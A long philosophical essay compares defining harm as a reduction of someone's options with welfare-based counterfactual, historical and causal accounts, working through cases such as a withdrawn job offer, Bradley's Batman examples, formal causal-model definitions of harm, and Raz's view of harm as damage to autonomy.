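# Defining harm as the reduction of another agent's options, and where the definition fails

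## What a definition of harm must do, and the proposal to define it by options

Courts award damages for harm, and many philosophers think that preventing it is the best reason a state can have for using force. But philosophers disagree about what harm is. On the most popular accounts, to harm someone is to reduce their welfare, that is, to make their life go worse for them. On other accounts, to harm someone is to leave them with fewer or less valuable options, meaning things they could do or become if they chose to.

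Making someone's life worse and reducing her options usually go together. Someone who breaks a pianist's hand makes her life worse and also prevents her from giving concerts. But an act can reduce a person's options without making her life worse. Ana has job offers from a museum, a school and an insurance company. She has settled on the museum and would have refused the insurance job whatever happened. A former colleague with a grudge secretly persuades the insurance company to cancel its offer. Ana takes the museum job as planned and never learns what the colleague did.

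On the welfare view the colleague did Ana no harm, because her life goes exactly as it would have gone without the call. On the options view he did, because a job she could have had that morning was gone by the afternoon. If Ana might have changed her mind, the welfare view can also count the loss, since a fallback is worth having. The case therefore tests the options view only if she would not have changed her mind, and the question is then whether an option matters to someone who would never use it.

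### The definition and its three choices

Under the option-reduction definition, A harms B if and only if A's conduct leaves B with fewer or less valuable options than B has in some baseline, the situation with which B's actual situation is compared. B's option set is all the options open to B at a given time. Let S be the set B ends up with, S₀ the set B has in the baseline, and V some way of measuring option sets. Then A harms B if and only if A's conduct brings it about that V(S) < V(S₀). Using the formula requires deciding what goes into the sets, what V is, and how to choose the baseline that gives S₀.

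The definition needs a rule for what counts as an option. Ana could accept the insurance job, or accept it while wearing a green hat, but nobody wants to count those as two options. She could also rob the insurance company, which raises the question of whether immoral options count. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Limits of Law*, the philosopher Joseph Raz holds that the state should secure an adequate range of valuable options for everyone but need not protect worthless ones. Wall, in *Autonomy and Options*, disagrees about the bad ones, arguing that at least some people need access to options that are immoral in some respect to have an adequate set. A rule about what counts can settle Ana's case before anyone measures her options. If an option counts only when the person has some interest in taking it, the insurance job was never in her set and the colleague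 removed nothing.

Suppose it does count, and that Ana would rate the museum job at 9, the school at 7 and the insurance company at 3. Whether she has lost anything then depends on V.

| How the set is measured | Before | After | Has Ana lost anything? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of offers | 3 | 2 | Yes |
| Sum of the ratings | 19 | 16 | Yes |
| Rating of the best offer | 9 | 9 | No |
| Adequacy (at least two offers rated 5 or more) | Adequate | Adequate | No |

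Measuring a set by its best member brings the options view very close to the welfare view, at least for people who choose well, because they lose something only when they lose the option they would have picked. Adequacy is a lenient standard, because a person can lose a lot and still have enough. Wall prefers to judge sets by whether they are optimal, which is a stricter standard. The phrase "fewer or less valuable" also causes a problem. If a recruiter replaces Ana's two weaker offers with one excellent one, she has fewer options but a better set. The definition, read literally, counts the recruiter's favour as a harm, so a workable version has to give priority to either number or value, or weigh one against the other.

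A definition of harm also needs a baseline. The simplest is the past, which means comparing what B has now with what B had before. Perry (2003), in *Harm, History, and Counterfactuals*, discusses a case from the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg. A kidnapper detains a model, who misses a beauty pageant where she would have won a million dollars. Feinberg held that she is no worse off than before the detention, and that the right comparison is with how she would have fared without it. He is plainly right that she has no less money than before. It is less clear that she has no fewer options, because the day before she could have entered the pageant and now she cannot. Perry, who thinks that harm does require a worsening over time, also counts her as harmed. So the choice of baseline is not independent of the choice of what to measure, and comparison with the past can identify harm in more cases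 if we measure options than if we measure winnings.

The past is still a poor baseline when several causes act at once. Immerman, in *Harm, baselines, and the worse than nothing account*, gives the example of a patient who keeps declining under a treatment that slows the disease. The patient is worse off than before, even though the doctor has helped. The same is true of options. When a physiotherapist slows a wasting disease, the patient can do less each month, but the physiotherapist has not taken any options away. This leads most writers to ask what would have happened without the conduct, which is the comparison the counterfactual account of harm uses for welfare.

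Another possibility is a moral baseline, which compares what B has with what B would have had if A had done everything A was obliged to do, and no more. Suppose the insurance company itself drops the post to save money, at a stage when it owes Ana nothing. She has lost an offer compared with what would otherwise have happened, but nothing compared with what the company owed her. Many people will find the second answer the natural one, but the drawback is that nobody can apply the definition until they have worked out what people owe each other. Immerman's own proposal is to ask whether the person is worse off than if the agent had done nothing to them. In the insurance company's case, the answer seems to depend on when we imagine the company starting to do nothing. If it starts before the company made its offer, Ana ends up with two offers either way, but if it starts afterwards, she would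 have had three.

### Being harmed, harming and wronging

People resist the thought that Ana came to no harm partly because the colleague behaved badly. It helps to separate a few notions that we confuse in ordinary speech.

Unruh (2022), in *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, imagines that Ann throws a stone and breaks Bob's nose. We can ask what makes Bob's condition a harmed one, and what makes it true that Ann harmed him. If a falling branch had broken his nose, Bob would be in the same condition, but nobody would be to blame. The option-reduction definition is about harming, since it concerns A's conduct. A matching definition of being harmed would leave out A and require only that B's options fall short of the baseline. Rabenberg (2015), in *Harm*, thinks that harming someone just is causing them to be harmed. Unruh warns that people often reject a theory of being harmed because of what it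 seems to imply about who did the harming.

Wronging someone differs from harming them in that it means breaching a duty owed to them. Feinberg made wronging part of his analysis of harming, at least in the sense relevant to law. He required the act to be faulty, to lack any justification or excuse, and to violate the other person's right. Perry drops these conditions. On his view, A harms B by setting back B's interests, and whether A was at fault bears on blame and liability. The cases seem to favour Perry. Rabenberg considers a billionaire who loses a thousand dollars, in one case by accident and in another to a thief. Only the thief wrongs the billionaire, but the loss is the same in both cases, and Rabenberg thinks the harm is too. (The philosopher Seana Shiffrin denies that the accidental loss harms the billionaire at all.) A person can also be wronged without being harmed. Perry accepts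 that a trespasser can violate a landowner's right without harming the landowner, and thinks the same of someone who tries to injure another person and fails, provided that the attempt causes no fright or other damage.

Harming someone can also be justified. Perry and Feinberg disagree about a rescuer who can save a person's life only by breaking their arm. Feinberg holds that the rescuer does not harm the victim, because the rescue outweighs the broken arm. Perry, following Shiffrin, holds that the rescuer does harm the victim and is right to do so. Much of this dispute goes away if we distinguish pro tanto harm, which is harm in some respect, from overall harm, which is harm on balance after counting the benefits. The broken arm is a pro tanto harm but not an overall harm. In terms of options, a broken arm closes some of them for a few weeks, while death closes all of them. Perry would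 not be satisfied with this, because he doubts that a person's various interests add up to a single total by which to judge the balance.

These distinctions give the welfare view a good reply about Ana, which is that the colleague wronged her by meddling in her affairs behind her back but did not harm her. Much of the intuition that she was harmed seems to disappear if a clerical error at the insurance company deletes the offer instead. This suggests that the intuition is partly a response to the wrong, which is some evidence against the options view, though not much, since intuitions about very small losses are weak.

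### What a definition of harm is for

The choice between definitions matters most because of the harm principle, which John Stuart Mill set out in *On Liberty* in 1859. Mill wrote that the only purpose for which a civilised community may rightly exercise power over one of its members against their will is "to prevent harm to others"; the person's own good is not a sufficient reason. The definition of harm therefore settles what the state may forbid. Holtug (2002), in *The Harm Principle*, points out that if any negative effect on a person may count, the principle does too little to protect liberty, and he argues that none of the narrower conceptions he considers makes it plausible either. The option-reduction definition can be very wide. Renting the last empty flat in a street could count as harming everyone else who was looking there, because it leaves them with one option fewer. Feinberg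 kept his own version of the principle narrow by requiring a wrongful setback, which excludes losing a tennis match or losing customers to a rival with a better product. Mill's text gives some support to both sides. His description of freedom as "pursuing our own good in our own way", so long as nobody deprives others of theirs, sounds like a concern with options, but he rests the whole doctrine on utility. Folland (2022), in *The Harm Principle and the Nature of Harm*, replies to critics that the principle can be plausible without a complete and problem-free account of harm. That may be so, but a legislator still needs to know whether acts like renting the last flat count as harm.

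Ben Bradley, a philosopher who doubts that the concept of harm is fit for the work that ethics gives it, proposed in 2012 a list of tests for any theory of harm. Rabenberg and Unruh both draw on it. In plain words, a theory should:

- fit the clear cases, finding harm where there evidently is some and none where there evidently is none;
- apply to different kinds of being, and not only to healthy adult humans;
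- leave it open whether the harmful act was morally wrong;
- identify a common core that all harms share, which a list of harms would not do;
- stay neutral between theories of welfare, so that people who disagree about what makes a life go well can all use it;
- make harm something worth caring about when one plans one's own life;
- make harm the sort of thing that moral rules could sensibly restrict.

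Rabenberg accepts the first five tests but is uneasy about the two on importance. Read strictly, those two would imply that minor harms are not harms, because it makes little sense to worry about them. He treats the whole list as guidance, which seems sensible. Unruh uses only three of the tests: fit, neutrality about welfare, and the common core.

The option-reduction definition does well on the common core, since it reduces every harm to one formula. It does less well on the other tests. Using a moral baseline would build a judgment about duties into the definition. Shiffrin's theory explains harm as a clash between a person's condition and their will, and Rabenberg objects that he doubts mice have wills but is sure they can be harmed. Animals are also a problem for the option-reduction definition, because an option is something one could do if one chose to, and its defender must explain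 in what sense a mouse chooses. Ana's insurance job is a problem for the importance test, because it is hard to say why she should care about it.

Failing one or two tests would not rule out the proposal, because its rivals fail some too. *A Simple Analysis of Harm* compares two leading accounts. On the first, an event harms people if they would have been better off without it. On the second, it harms them by causing them to be in a bad state. The paper concludes that probably neither is true. Tahzib, in *What Is the Explanatory Role of the Harm Principle*, would prefer philosophers to theorise much less with the concept of harm and to compare whole theories of morality and justice directly.

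### Why options appeal

Options are attractive partly because they seem observable. Anyone can count Ana's written offers without knowing how she feels about her life. Machine-learning researchers have developed this idea extensively with empowerment, a measure in bits of how much an agent's actions can influence its future states. But whether someone has an option depends on what would happen if they tried to take it, and that is not always visible. If the insurance company would have withdrawn its offer as soon as Ana asked about pay, the offer would still look firm on paper.

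Defining harm by options also seems to respect differences in taste. Suppose two people hold the same three offers, and one loves museums while the other cannot stand them. To assess a loss in welfare, we have to find out which person is which, but we can count their offers without knowing. This advantage disappears once the measure uses ratings, as two of the four in the table do explicitly and the adequacy test does through its threshold, because somebody then has to ask Ana what she likes.

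For political philosophers, the definition's most important attraction is that it appears to need no theory of the good life. Many liberals, including John Rawls and Ronald Dworkin, hold that the state should be neutral between rival ideas of how to live, and more options look useful to almost anyone, whatever they want. Raz also thinks that depriving people of opportunities can harm them, but he does not claim this neutrality. He counts only valuable options, and someone has to judge which those are. The words "less valuable" in the option-reduction definition require the same judgment. A defender could remove those words and count only the number of options, but then losing the insurance job would be just as bad for Ana as losing the museum job she wanted.

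## Harm as being made worse off

The welfare view easily explains why losing the museum job would be worse for Ana than losing the insurance job. She was going to take the museum job, and her life would have gone better with it. The same explanation works for ordinary harms. Johansson and Risberg, in *A Simple Analysis of Harm*, mention losing a job, missing a flight and breaking a leg, all of which normally make a person's life go worse. They add that losing a job is less plausibly a harm if the job was not worth keeping. And if harm is a loss of welfare, nobody needs a further argument for wanting to avoid it.

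Painless killing is perhaps the best evidence for the view. Someone killed instantly in their sleep feels nothing, and being dead does not hurt, but killing them is about as clear a harm as there is. A welfare theorist can explain that the victim loses the good years they would otherwise have had. An options theorist can say that death closes every option, but to explain why killing a healthy person is worse than hastening the death of someone in agony, they must also say something about what those options were worth.

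### The counterfactual account and its rivals

To say that someone is worse off is to make a comparison, and accounts of harm differ mostly in what they compare.

- On the counterfactual account, an event harms a person overall if and only if that person would have been better off, on the whole, had the event not occurred.
- On the historical account, an event harms a person if and only if it causes that person to be worse off than before.
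- On the causal account, an event harms a person if and only if it causes that person to be in a bad state.
- On the hybrid account, a person suffers harm if and only if their life contains things that are bad for them, such as pain, or they have less well-being than before.

*Harm: Omission, Preemption, Freedom* (Hanna 2016) states the counterfactual account in terms of possible worlds: an event harms a person if they fare better in the most similar world where the event doesn't happen. *What it means for an event to harm* (Zhou 2024) defends the historical account. Unruh's hybrid account is about suffering harm, so it needs a theory of causation to determine who harmed whom.

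The historical account has trouble with people who were about to improve. *A Simple Analysis of Harm* describes a boy recovering from a long illness whose mother, not wanting him to get well, gives him a drug that makes some of his symptoms chronic. He ends up exactly as ill as he was before the drug, so the historical account implies that she has not harmed him. Unruh replies to a similar case that the patient is still worse off than before falling ill, and that whoever delays the recovery makes the harm last longer. But this reply does not help with a person born with a painful condition, who has never been better off. The hybrid account therefore counts pain as harm whatever came before it. It keeps the comparison with the past for cases such as a brilliant professor who loses a few IQ points to a drug. She has lost something, although she is still brilliant and so not in a bad state.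 Shiffrin, who thinks that harm requires no comparison, seems willing to say that such people suffer no harm.

The causal account depends on what counts as a bad state. If it is a state that is bad in itself, painless killing harms nobody. If it is a state without which the person would have been better off, some generous acts are harmful. Suppose Batman gives Robin a very good set of golf clubs, but would otherwise have given him an excellent set. Robin would have been better off with the excellent set, so on this definition the gift harmed him. The counterfactual account has the same implication. Northcott, in *Harm and Causation*, proposes a contrastive version, in which we ask what an event caused compared with a particular alternative. Batman's gift helped Robin compared with no gift, but did not help him compared with the excellent set. This version is sensible, but it requires someone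 to choose the alternative.

Johansson and Risberg themselves propose that to harm someone just is to affect their well-being adversely, and they do not analyse "adversely affect" any further. Their proposal fits the cases because we can usually tell when something has affected a person badly, but it is less useful when we can't.

### Counting options as part of welfare

The counterfactual account does not specify what makes a life go well, so how much a lost option matters depends on which theory of welfare we add. Its supporters usually regard this neutrality as a strength, but De Villiers-Botha (2018), in *Harm: The counterfactual comparative account, the omission and pre-emption problems, and well-being*, argues that the account only appears neutral.

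Hedonists hold that only pleasure is good for a person in itself, and only pain is bad. For them, an option is worth the pleasure it leads to, including the comfort of having a fallback, minus any worry about choosing. Ana never learns about her colleague's call, so she does not lose even that comfort.

Desire theorists hold that a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want. Options are mostly a means to this, but people can also want an option for its own sake. Many people who have no intention of leaving their country would hate to lose the right to leave it. If Ana wanted to keep the insurance offer open until she had signed with the museum, her colleague frustrated that desire, whether or not she ever finds out. (The theory gives less plausible answers about people who have stopped wanting what they cannot have.)

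On an objective-list theory, some things, such as friendship and knowledge, are good for a person whether or not the person enjoys or wants them. If freedom of choice is also on the list, losing an option can in itself make Ana's life slightly worse. The theorist still has to decide how much weight to give freedom, and whether a job that Ana would always have refused adds to hers.

A welfare theorist can agree that options matter, even for their own sake, and still deny that harm consists in losing them. The two views differ when a person loses an option and gains something else. For the welfare theorist, freedom is at most one good among several, so other gains can outweigh a partial loss of it, whereas on the option-reduction definition nothing outside the option set can make up for a loss inside it.

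We can also calculate an option's value as a means. Using Ana's ratings of 9, 7 and 3, we count having no job as 0 and assume that the museum and the school each have an independent one in ten chance of withdrawing their offer. Ana would need the insurance job only if both withdrew, which has a probability of 0.01, so the insurance offer is worth 0.01 × 3 = 0.03 points to her. The colleague therefore lowered the expected rating of Ana's outcome by 0.03 points. But the counterfactual account, in its usual form, compares how a life goes with how it would have gone. If the museum keeps its word, the account implies that the colleague exposed Ana to a very small risk and did her no harm.

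### Golf Clubs

The best-known objections to the counterfactual account come from Ben Bradley's 2012 paper. In his Golf Clubs case, Batman buys a set of clubs for Robin, who would have been happy to get them, but the Joker persuades Batman to keep them. Robin would have been better off if Batman had not kept the clubs, so the account seems to imply that Batman harmed him. Bradley thinks Batman merely failed to benefit him. Philosophers call this the omission problem.

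Hanna first argues that the counterfactual account does not imply that every failure to benefit someone is a harm. Suppose Batman considers giving Robin the Batmobile and decides against it. Without that decision, he might have stayed undecided or forgotten the idea, so it is not clear that Robin would have had a new car. In Golf Clubs, though, Batman already intended to hand over the clubs. Hanna accepts that Batman harmed Robin a little by changing his mind. Hanna reasons that if the Joker harmed Robin, it was by keeping him from getting the clubs. But the Joker did this only through Batman's change of mind, which had exactly the same effect on Robin. So if the Joker's interference was a harm, Batman's change of mind was too.

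Someone who thinks that neither of them harmed Robin can still keep the counterfactual account. Hanna suggests adopting a theory of welfare on which golf clubs make no difference to how well a life goes, or requiring a harm to be of some minimum size. Klocksiem gives a different defense in *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm*, using a case in which Archie buys a hat for Jughead and then keeps it. Klocksiem argues that Archie's change of mind suggests he was never very likely to give the hat away, so Jughead might not have got it anyway. Hanna agrees if Archie's reasons were selfish, but replies that if Archie meant to give Jughead the hat until a rude fashion critic mocked it, Jughead probably would have got it had Archie not changed his mind.

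The argument from the Joker seems right. People who blame only the Joker are probably responding to his malice, much as people who think Ana's colleague harmed her may be responding to his grudge. But Hanna's position oddly implies that a Batman who never thinks of giving Robin anything does not harm him, while a more generous Batman who plans a present and wavers does.

Defining harm as being made worse off also gives harm less moral weight than most people do. Shiffrin (2012), in *Harm and Its Moral Significance*, points out that preventing and relieving harm seems to matter more than providing benefits of similar size, although the standard accounts treat the two as symmetrical. Similarly, Unruh notes that people can generally claim compensation for a loss of welfare but not for a benefit that never arrived. Hanna replies that we don't need a definition of harm to determine how much each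 harm matters, because we can use theories of rights and desert for that. This is fair, but a legislator applying Mill's harm principle would then have to sort through a very large number of harms without any help from the definition.

### Heart Attack

In Bradley's other case, Batman dies of a heart attack just before a flaming cannonball would have killed him. He would have died anyway, so on the counterfactual account the heart attack did not harm him, unless the cannonball would have been less painful. This is a case of preemption, in which one cause produces an effect that another would otherwise have produced.

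Hanna replies that the heart attack was a pro tanto harm but not an overall harm. He starts from a theory on which an event is a pro tanto harm if it is bad for the person in itself, brings about something bad, or prevents something good. The heart attack qualifies because it hurt. But it did not prevent any good years, since the cannonball would have killed Batman a moment later. Hanna wants the heart attack's deadliness to count as well, so he adds that an event is a pro tanto harm if it belongs to a group of events that together meet one of the other conditions. Together, the heart attack and the cannonball deprived Batman of the rest of his life. To argue that the heart attack was not an overall harm, Hanna uses Bradley's concession that if Batman had known one or the other was about to kill him, he would have had no reason to care which, apart from the pain.

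The problem with the addition is that the cannonball belongs to the group too, so it counts as a pro tanto harm to Batman even though it hit a corpse. Johansson and Risberg object on different grounds, saying that a stock market crash can damage an economy even if something equally damaging would have happened in its place. If that is right, making a thing worse is not the same as leaving it worse than it would otherwise have been. For Unruh, a man whose nose is broken has suffered harm whether or not someone else would otherwise have done it, though this may well affect what we say about the person who broke it.

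### Dark Knight

Bradley also uses a case from Alastair Norcross. Bobby Knight loses his temper with a philosopher, Phil, and chokes him. Knight has been learning anger-management techniques, and if he had not used them he would have dismembered Phil. On the counterfactual account, the choking therefore benefited Phil overall. As Bradley says, people could then turn their assaults into benefits by becoming the sort of person who would otherwise do something much worse.

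Hanna thinks that whether choking Phil harms him depends on how much control Knight has. If choking Phil is the only way Knight can stop himself from dismembering him, it benefits Phil. If Knight is acting freely, Hanna thinks the account needs revising. On his revised principle, a free act harms a person overall if and only if that person would have been better off had the agent not freely performed an act of that type. The type depends on the agent's fundamental intention, which explains both what he did and what he would have done instead. Knight's fundamental intention was to hurt Phil, and he intended to restrain himself only in how he did it. So we compare the choking with no attack at all, and it was a harm. The revision assumes that people who act freely could have acted otherwise. Hanna says that if this is false, he would go back to the original account and accept that the choking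 was a benefit.

Hanna tests the principle on a harder case. Knight wants to steal Phil's savings, but he knows that if he kicks Phil first, he will feel sorry for him and relent, so he kicks him. The kick and the theft seem to have different intentions behind them, so the principle appears to count the kick as a benefit. Hanna answers that if Knight cannot control what he will do later, the kick really is a benefit. If instead Knight is willing to spare the savings only if he gets to kick Phil, then his fundamental intention is to steal from Phil or kick him. Either-or intentions like this may exist, but Hanna seems to have chosen this description to get the right answer.

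A bigger problem is that the principle only removes alternatives that belong to the same agent. Suppose Knight's brother, rather than Knight, would have dismembered Phil, but gives up because Knight attacks first. Knight's own intentions do not bring the brother into the comparison, and Hanna accepts that cases with two agents go the same way as Heart Attack. So the choking is a harm if the worse attacker was Knight himself and a benefit if it was his brother, although Phil has the same bruises in both cases. In *Actualism and Joint Harm*, Thieme (2025) argues that the leading accounts make a more general mistake by holding fixed what else people would freely choose to do, and he argues for an account that does not.

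### Which alternatives to compare

Thieme (2024), in *The Question-Centered Account of Harm and Benefit*, tries to fix the counterfactual account by restricting the acts to which it directly applies. In his main example, Arya has a painful disease and must take one of three drugs. The red drug would cure her. One blue drug would help a little but leave her with a life not worth living, and the other would leave her even worse off. Arya knows none of this and likes blue, so she takes a blue drug, which happens to be the better one. If she hadn't taken it, she would have taken the worse one. On the counterfactual account, the drug she took benefited her, but she had no good reason to take it when she could have had the cure. Thieme says we should compare taking the red drug with taking a blue one.

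His general method is to sort the available outcomes into two groups, according to whether the person's life would be close enough to the best available to be worth wanting. A life is close enough if it resembles the best outcome more than the worst. Total welfare matters most to the resemblance, but whether things are getting better or worse for the person also counts. An act is an overall harm if it guarantees an outcome in the lower group. In Thieme's version of Dark Knight, Jill punches Jack, a rising film star, and disfigures him. She would otherwise have shot him, but she could also have left him alone. The punch harmed Jack because his ruined career puts the outcome in the same group as being shot.

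It is less clear that the method works for Phil. If he recovers from the choking in a week, his life will be far more like it would have been if Knight had left him alone than if Knight had dismembered him. The choking then falls in the upper group and counts as a benefit, which is the result everyone was trying to avoid. Thieme accepts something similar about Claire, who runs a hedge fund. She can hold her positions and do very well, buy into one company and lose slightly, or buy into either of two others and be ruined. She takes the slight loss, and Thieme says that this benefits her overall. Yet without the two ruinous options, the slight loss would have been the worst outcome available and would have counted as a harm.

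In *The New Challenge of Preemption and Overdetermination* (2026), Thieme argues that no version of the counterfactual account can be right, because harm also involves grounding, where one fact holds in virtue of another. A case from *A Simple Analysis of Harm* helps to show how grounding differs from what would have happened otherwise. Robin is in intense pain, and an all-knowing being therefore believes that he is. If the being had not believed it, that would have been because Robin was not in pain, so Robin would have been better off. But he is badly off because of the pain, not the belief.

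Wingårdh (2026), in *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm*, thinks that all these special cases have limited force, and that the account fails for most ordinary harms. In most of them, he argues, it is neither true that the victim would have been better off without the harm nor true that they would not have been. Peet and Pitcovski (2022), in *Counterfactuals, Indeterminacy, and Value*, reach a related conclusion from physics. If physical processes involve chance in the way our best theories suggest, then on the standard approach to counterfactuals there is no fact about whether an event was terribly harmful or highly beneficial. Suppose a cyclist breaks her leg and spends six weeks at home. Without the accident she would have spent those weeks on the roads, where she might have been fine or might have died under a lorry. A natural reply is to appeal to what would probably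 have happened, which saves most of our judgments but gives up the claim that harm consists in the victim's being worse off than they would have been.

### The same difficulties for options

Like "worse off", "reduction" is a comparison, so a person's baseline options raise the same difficulties as the welfare they would otherwise have had.

A variant of Heart Attack shows this. Dora is working in a room with one door, and Carl locks it from the outside. Erik was on his way to do the same thing, but he finds the door locked and leaves. If the baseline is what would have happened without Carl's conduct, Carl did not reduce Dora's options, because Erik would have locked her in anyway. Erik did not reduce them either, because he never touched the lock, so on this baseline no one has harmed Dora even though she cannot get out.

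Comparing Dora's options now with those she had before gives a better answer, since five minutes ago she could leave and now she cannot. But suppose the door is already jammed, and Carl sends away a locksmith who was about to free it. Dora can still do everything she could do five minutes ago, just as the boy whose mother drugged him was no more ill than before. An options theorist might reply that five minutes ago she still had the option of leaving at noon. She did, but only because the locksmith would have opened the door if Carl had not interfered, so the comparison with the past now includes a claim about what would have happened otherwise.

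Switching from welfare to options doesn't help solve the baseline problem, because the other cases carry over too. When Batman changes his mind, Robin loses the chance he would otherwise have had to play with his own clubs. If Knight locks Phil in a bedroom but would otherwise have chained him to a radiator, he leaves Phil with more options than Phil would have had. Hanna's replies also apply to options, as do the objections to them.

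The options view may do better against Wingårdh's objection. We have to follow two lives for years to compare how well they go, and small accidents can lead to almost any outcome, but we only have to know about the door to compare what Dora can do this morning with what she could have done. The advantage is smaller if an option is something a person could become, such as a concert pianist, because whether she has that option depends on what would happen over many years if she tried.

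### Two formal definitions

Computer scientists have tried to define harm precisely enough for a machine to take it into account. They use causal models, which consist of variables and equations for how each variable depends on others. They work out what would have happened by changing the value of one variable and recalculating the rest.

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) begins with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have a recovery rate of 80%, so a trial that records only survival cannot distinguish them. But only treatment 2 kills patients, including some who would have recovered without it. The figures below assume that it kills those patients at the same rate as the others.

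| Share of all patients | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recover | 80% | 80% |
| Recover, but would have died untreated | 30% | 40% |
| Die, but would have recovered untreated | 0% | 10% |
| Net gain in recoveries over no treatment | 30% | 30% |

Richens and colleagues define the harm of an action by comparing it with a default action, which in this case is giving no treatment. If y is the outcome that occurred, y\* an outcome that might have followed from the default action, and U the person's utility function (a numerical measure of how good each outcome is for them), then

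harm = Σ P(y\* | what happened) × max{0, U(y\*) − U(y)}

where the sum runs over the possible values of y\*. For each way things might have gone under the default, we take how much better off the person would have been, ignore it if they would have been worse off, and weight it by its probability. If survival is worth 1 and death 0, the expected harm of treatment 1 is 0 and that of treatment 2 is 0.1. Benefit has a matching definition, and the expected benefit minus the expected harm always equals the gain in expected utility over the default. This is why the last row of the table is the same for both treatments.

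A machine can then maximise U − λh, where h is the harm and λ sets how strongly to avoid it. With λ = 1, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.7. Richens and colleagues applied the method to trial data on the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole. With λ = 100, the best dose fell from 19.3 to 17.3 milligrams a day. They found that a somewhat lower dose than usual could cut the expected harm by 90% while reducing the drug's effect by only 2%. They also proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, maximising any objective that depends only on outcomes will lead to needlessly harmful actions in some changed circumstances.

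They handle preemption by holding some facts fixed. Suppose Alice steals Bob's golf clubs a moment before Eve would have stolen them. To work out what would have happened if Alice had left the clubs alone, they hold fixed the fact that Eve stole nothing. Bob then keeps his clubs, so Alice harmed him. The same method works for Dora if we hold fixed that Erik never locked the door.

But Richens and colleagues do not always do this. They compare two cases with the same equations. In one, Alice robs Bob of a dollar, which stops Eve from robbing him of two. In the other, Alice shoots Bob dead to stop Eve from torturing him to death. They hold Eve's behaviour fixed in the robbery and conclude that Alice harmed Bob. In the shooting they let it vary, because Alice's purpose was to prevent the torture, and conclude that she did not harm him. Both judgments are reasonable, but they depend on a choice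 about what to hold fixed, which the equations do not settle.

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, object to this freedom and use a general definition of causation instead. They replace the default action with a default utility, a level of welfare below which an outcome can count as harm. On their definition, an event harms someone if and only if the outcome is worse than the default, and the event, rather than some alternative, caused that outcome rather than a better one. Their definition of causation lets us hold other facts fixed, so it gives the right result in Heart Attack. Given that the cannonball did not kill Batman, he would have lived without the heart attack. For strict harm, they add the condition that the alternative would not actually have led to an even worse outcome.

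Their example of a self-driving car shows the difference between harm and strict harm. The car comes up behind a stationary vehicle and drives into a safety fence, injuring Bob, the self-driving car's driver. His injuries would have been much more severe if the car had done nothing. If the default is that Bob is uninjured, the car harmed him but did not strictly harm him. Bob replies that the car could have alerted him, and that he would have steered round the obstacle. If we add that alternative to the model and Bob is right about his driving, the car did strictly harm him. So Bob and the manufacturer can agree on the definition and still disagree about what the model should include.

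Choosing a default action rather than a default utility can also change the verdict. Beckers and colleagues imagine a doctor who prescribes the recommended medicine to a patient, who then has a very rare and severe allergic reaction. If the default action is to follow the guidelines, the doctor took it, so there was no harm under the definition from Richens and colleagues. This seems wrong, and using a default utility avoids it. Making "no medicine" the default action would also avoid it, but that would be a strange standard for judging doctors.

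Both definitions therefore need a causal model, a utility function and a default. Beckers and colleagues use the example of a customer who does not tip a waiter to show how much depends on the default. They take the default in the United States, where waiters rely on tips, to be that the waiter gets one, so the customer harmed him. In European countries where nobody expects a tip, they take the default to be no tip, so the customer did not harm him. They regard this flexibility as an advantage because it helps people see what they are disagreeing about.

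An options theorist could adapt either definition by replacing the utility function with V, the value of an option set. That would handle the case of Erik on the stairs, but the theorist would still have to choose a default. Suppose Carl, the caretaker, locks the building at six, as he does every evening, without knowing that Dora is upstairs. He has harmed her if the default is that she can leave whenever she likes, but not if it is whatever someone can do in a building after closing time.

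## Harm as damage to autonomy

Joseph Raz's *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) suggests how an options theorist could choose both a default and a way of valuing option sets. Raz values options for what they contribute to autonomy. A person is autonomous if they are, to a significant extent, the author of their own life. He sets the default by what people owe each other. On this approach, whether Carl the caretaker harmed Dora depends on whether he owed it to her to check upstairs before locking the building.

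### Raz's three conditions

Raz thinks autonomy has three conditions, which *The Promotion of Individual Autonomy in Environmental Ethics* (Davradou and Wood, 2000) lists as appropriate mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence. The mental abilities are those a person needs to form plans and carry them out. Independence is freedom from coercion and manipulation by other people.

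Wall discusses Raz's example of a man who has fallen into a pit that contains enough food and water to keep him alive. His mind works well and nobody is coercing or manipulating him, so all he lacks is options. He can decide when to eat and sleep, but such trivial choices don't let him lead his life on his own terms. Wall then considers two people who are better off but still lack options. One gets exactly the life they would have picked, but has no control over whether they get it. The other weighs up several careers, chooses one, and later discovers that the others were never open. Wall thinks that something is missing in both cases, because autonomy depends partly on what would have happened if the person had decided differently.

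Raz writes that "depriving a person of opportunities or of the ability to use them" is a way of harming them (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). A thief harms an owner by taking away the opportunity to use the property or exchange it for something else. Someone who breaks a pianist's hand takes away her ability to use the opportunities she still has to perform. Raz adds that we can also harm people by frustrating the projects and relationships they have already taken up.

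The last of these is hard to express as a number of options. Wall gives the example of a man who has organised his life around a family farm while market pressures are driving such farms out of business. He might have a dozen other jobs open to him and still be unable to go on with the life he chose. Raz observes that the longer and more deeply people commit themselves to a project, the less able they are to replace it with another. Wall uses the term "vital options" for the options a person needs to continue the life they have chosen. If Wall is right, V has to take account of a person's history. The same farm might be a vital option for one brother and unimportant to the other, who left for the city at eighteen.

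### An adequate range

Raz thinks people need enough options, rather than as many as possible. They have enough if they can exercise, throughout their lives, all the capacities that human beings have an innate drive to exercise, and are also free not to develop any of them. These drives include moving around, stimulating the senses, engaging the imagination and the affections, and occupying the mind. A town where everyone had to work in the same mine would fail this test even if its shops sold forty brands of breakfast cereal. Raz also counts only valuable options, although *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* (2025) argues that he goes too far in holding that bad options make no difference to the value of autonomy.

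Wall has three doubts about the test. The Old Order Amish have plenty of opportunities to move around, use their senses, love each other and occupy their minds, so their community seems to pass. Yet Wall thinks it surely does not offer them an adequate range of options. The test also concerns drives that everyone shares, when what a particular person needs may depend on their nature. Finally, an adequate set of options can often be improved. If Henry already has enough options and we could give him another that would interest him, his autonomy gives us a reason to do so.

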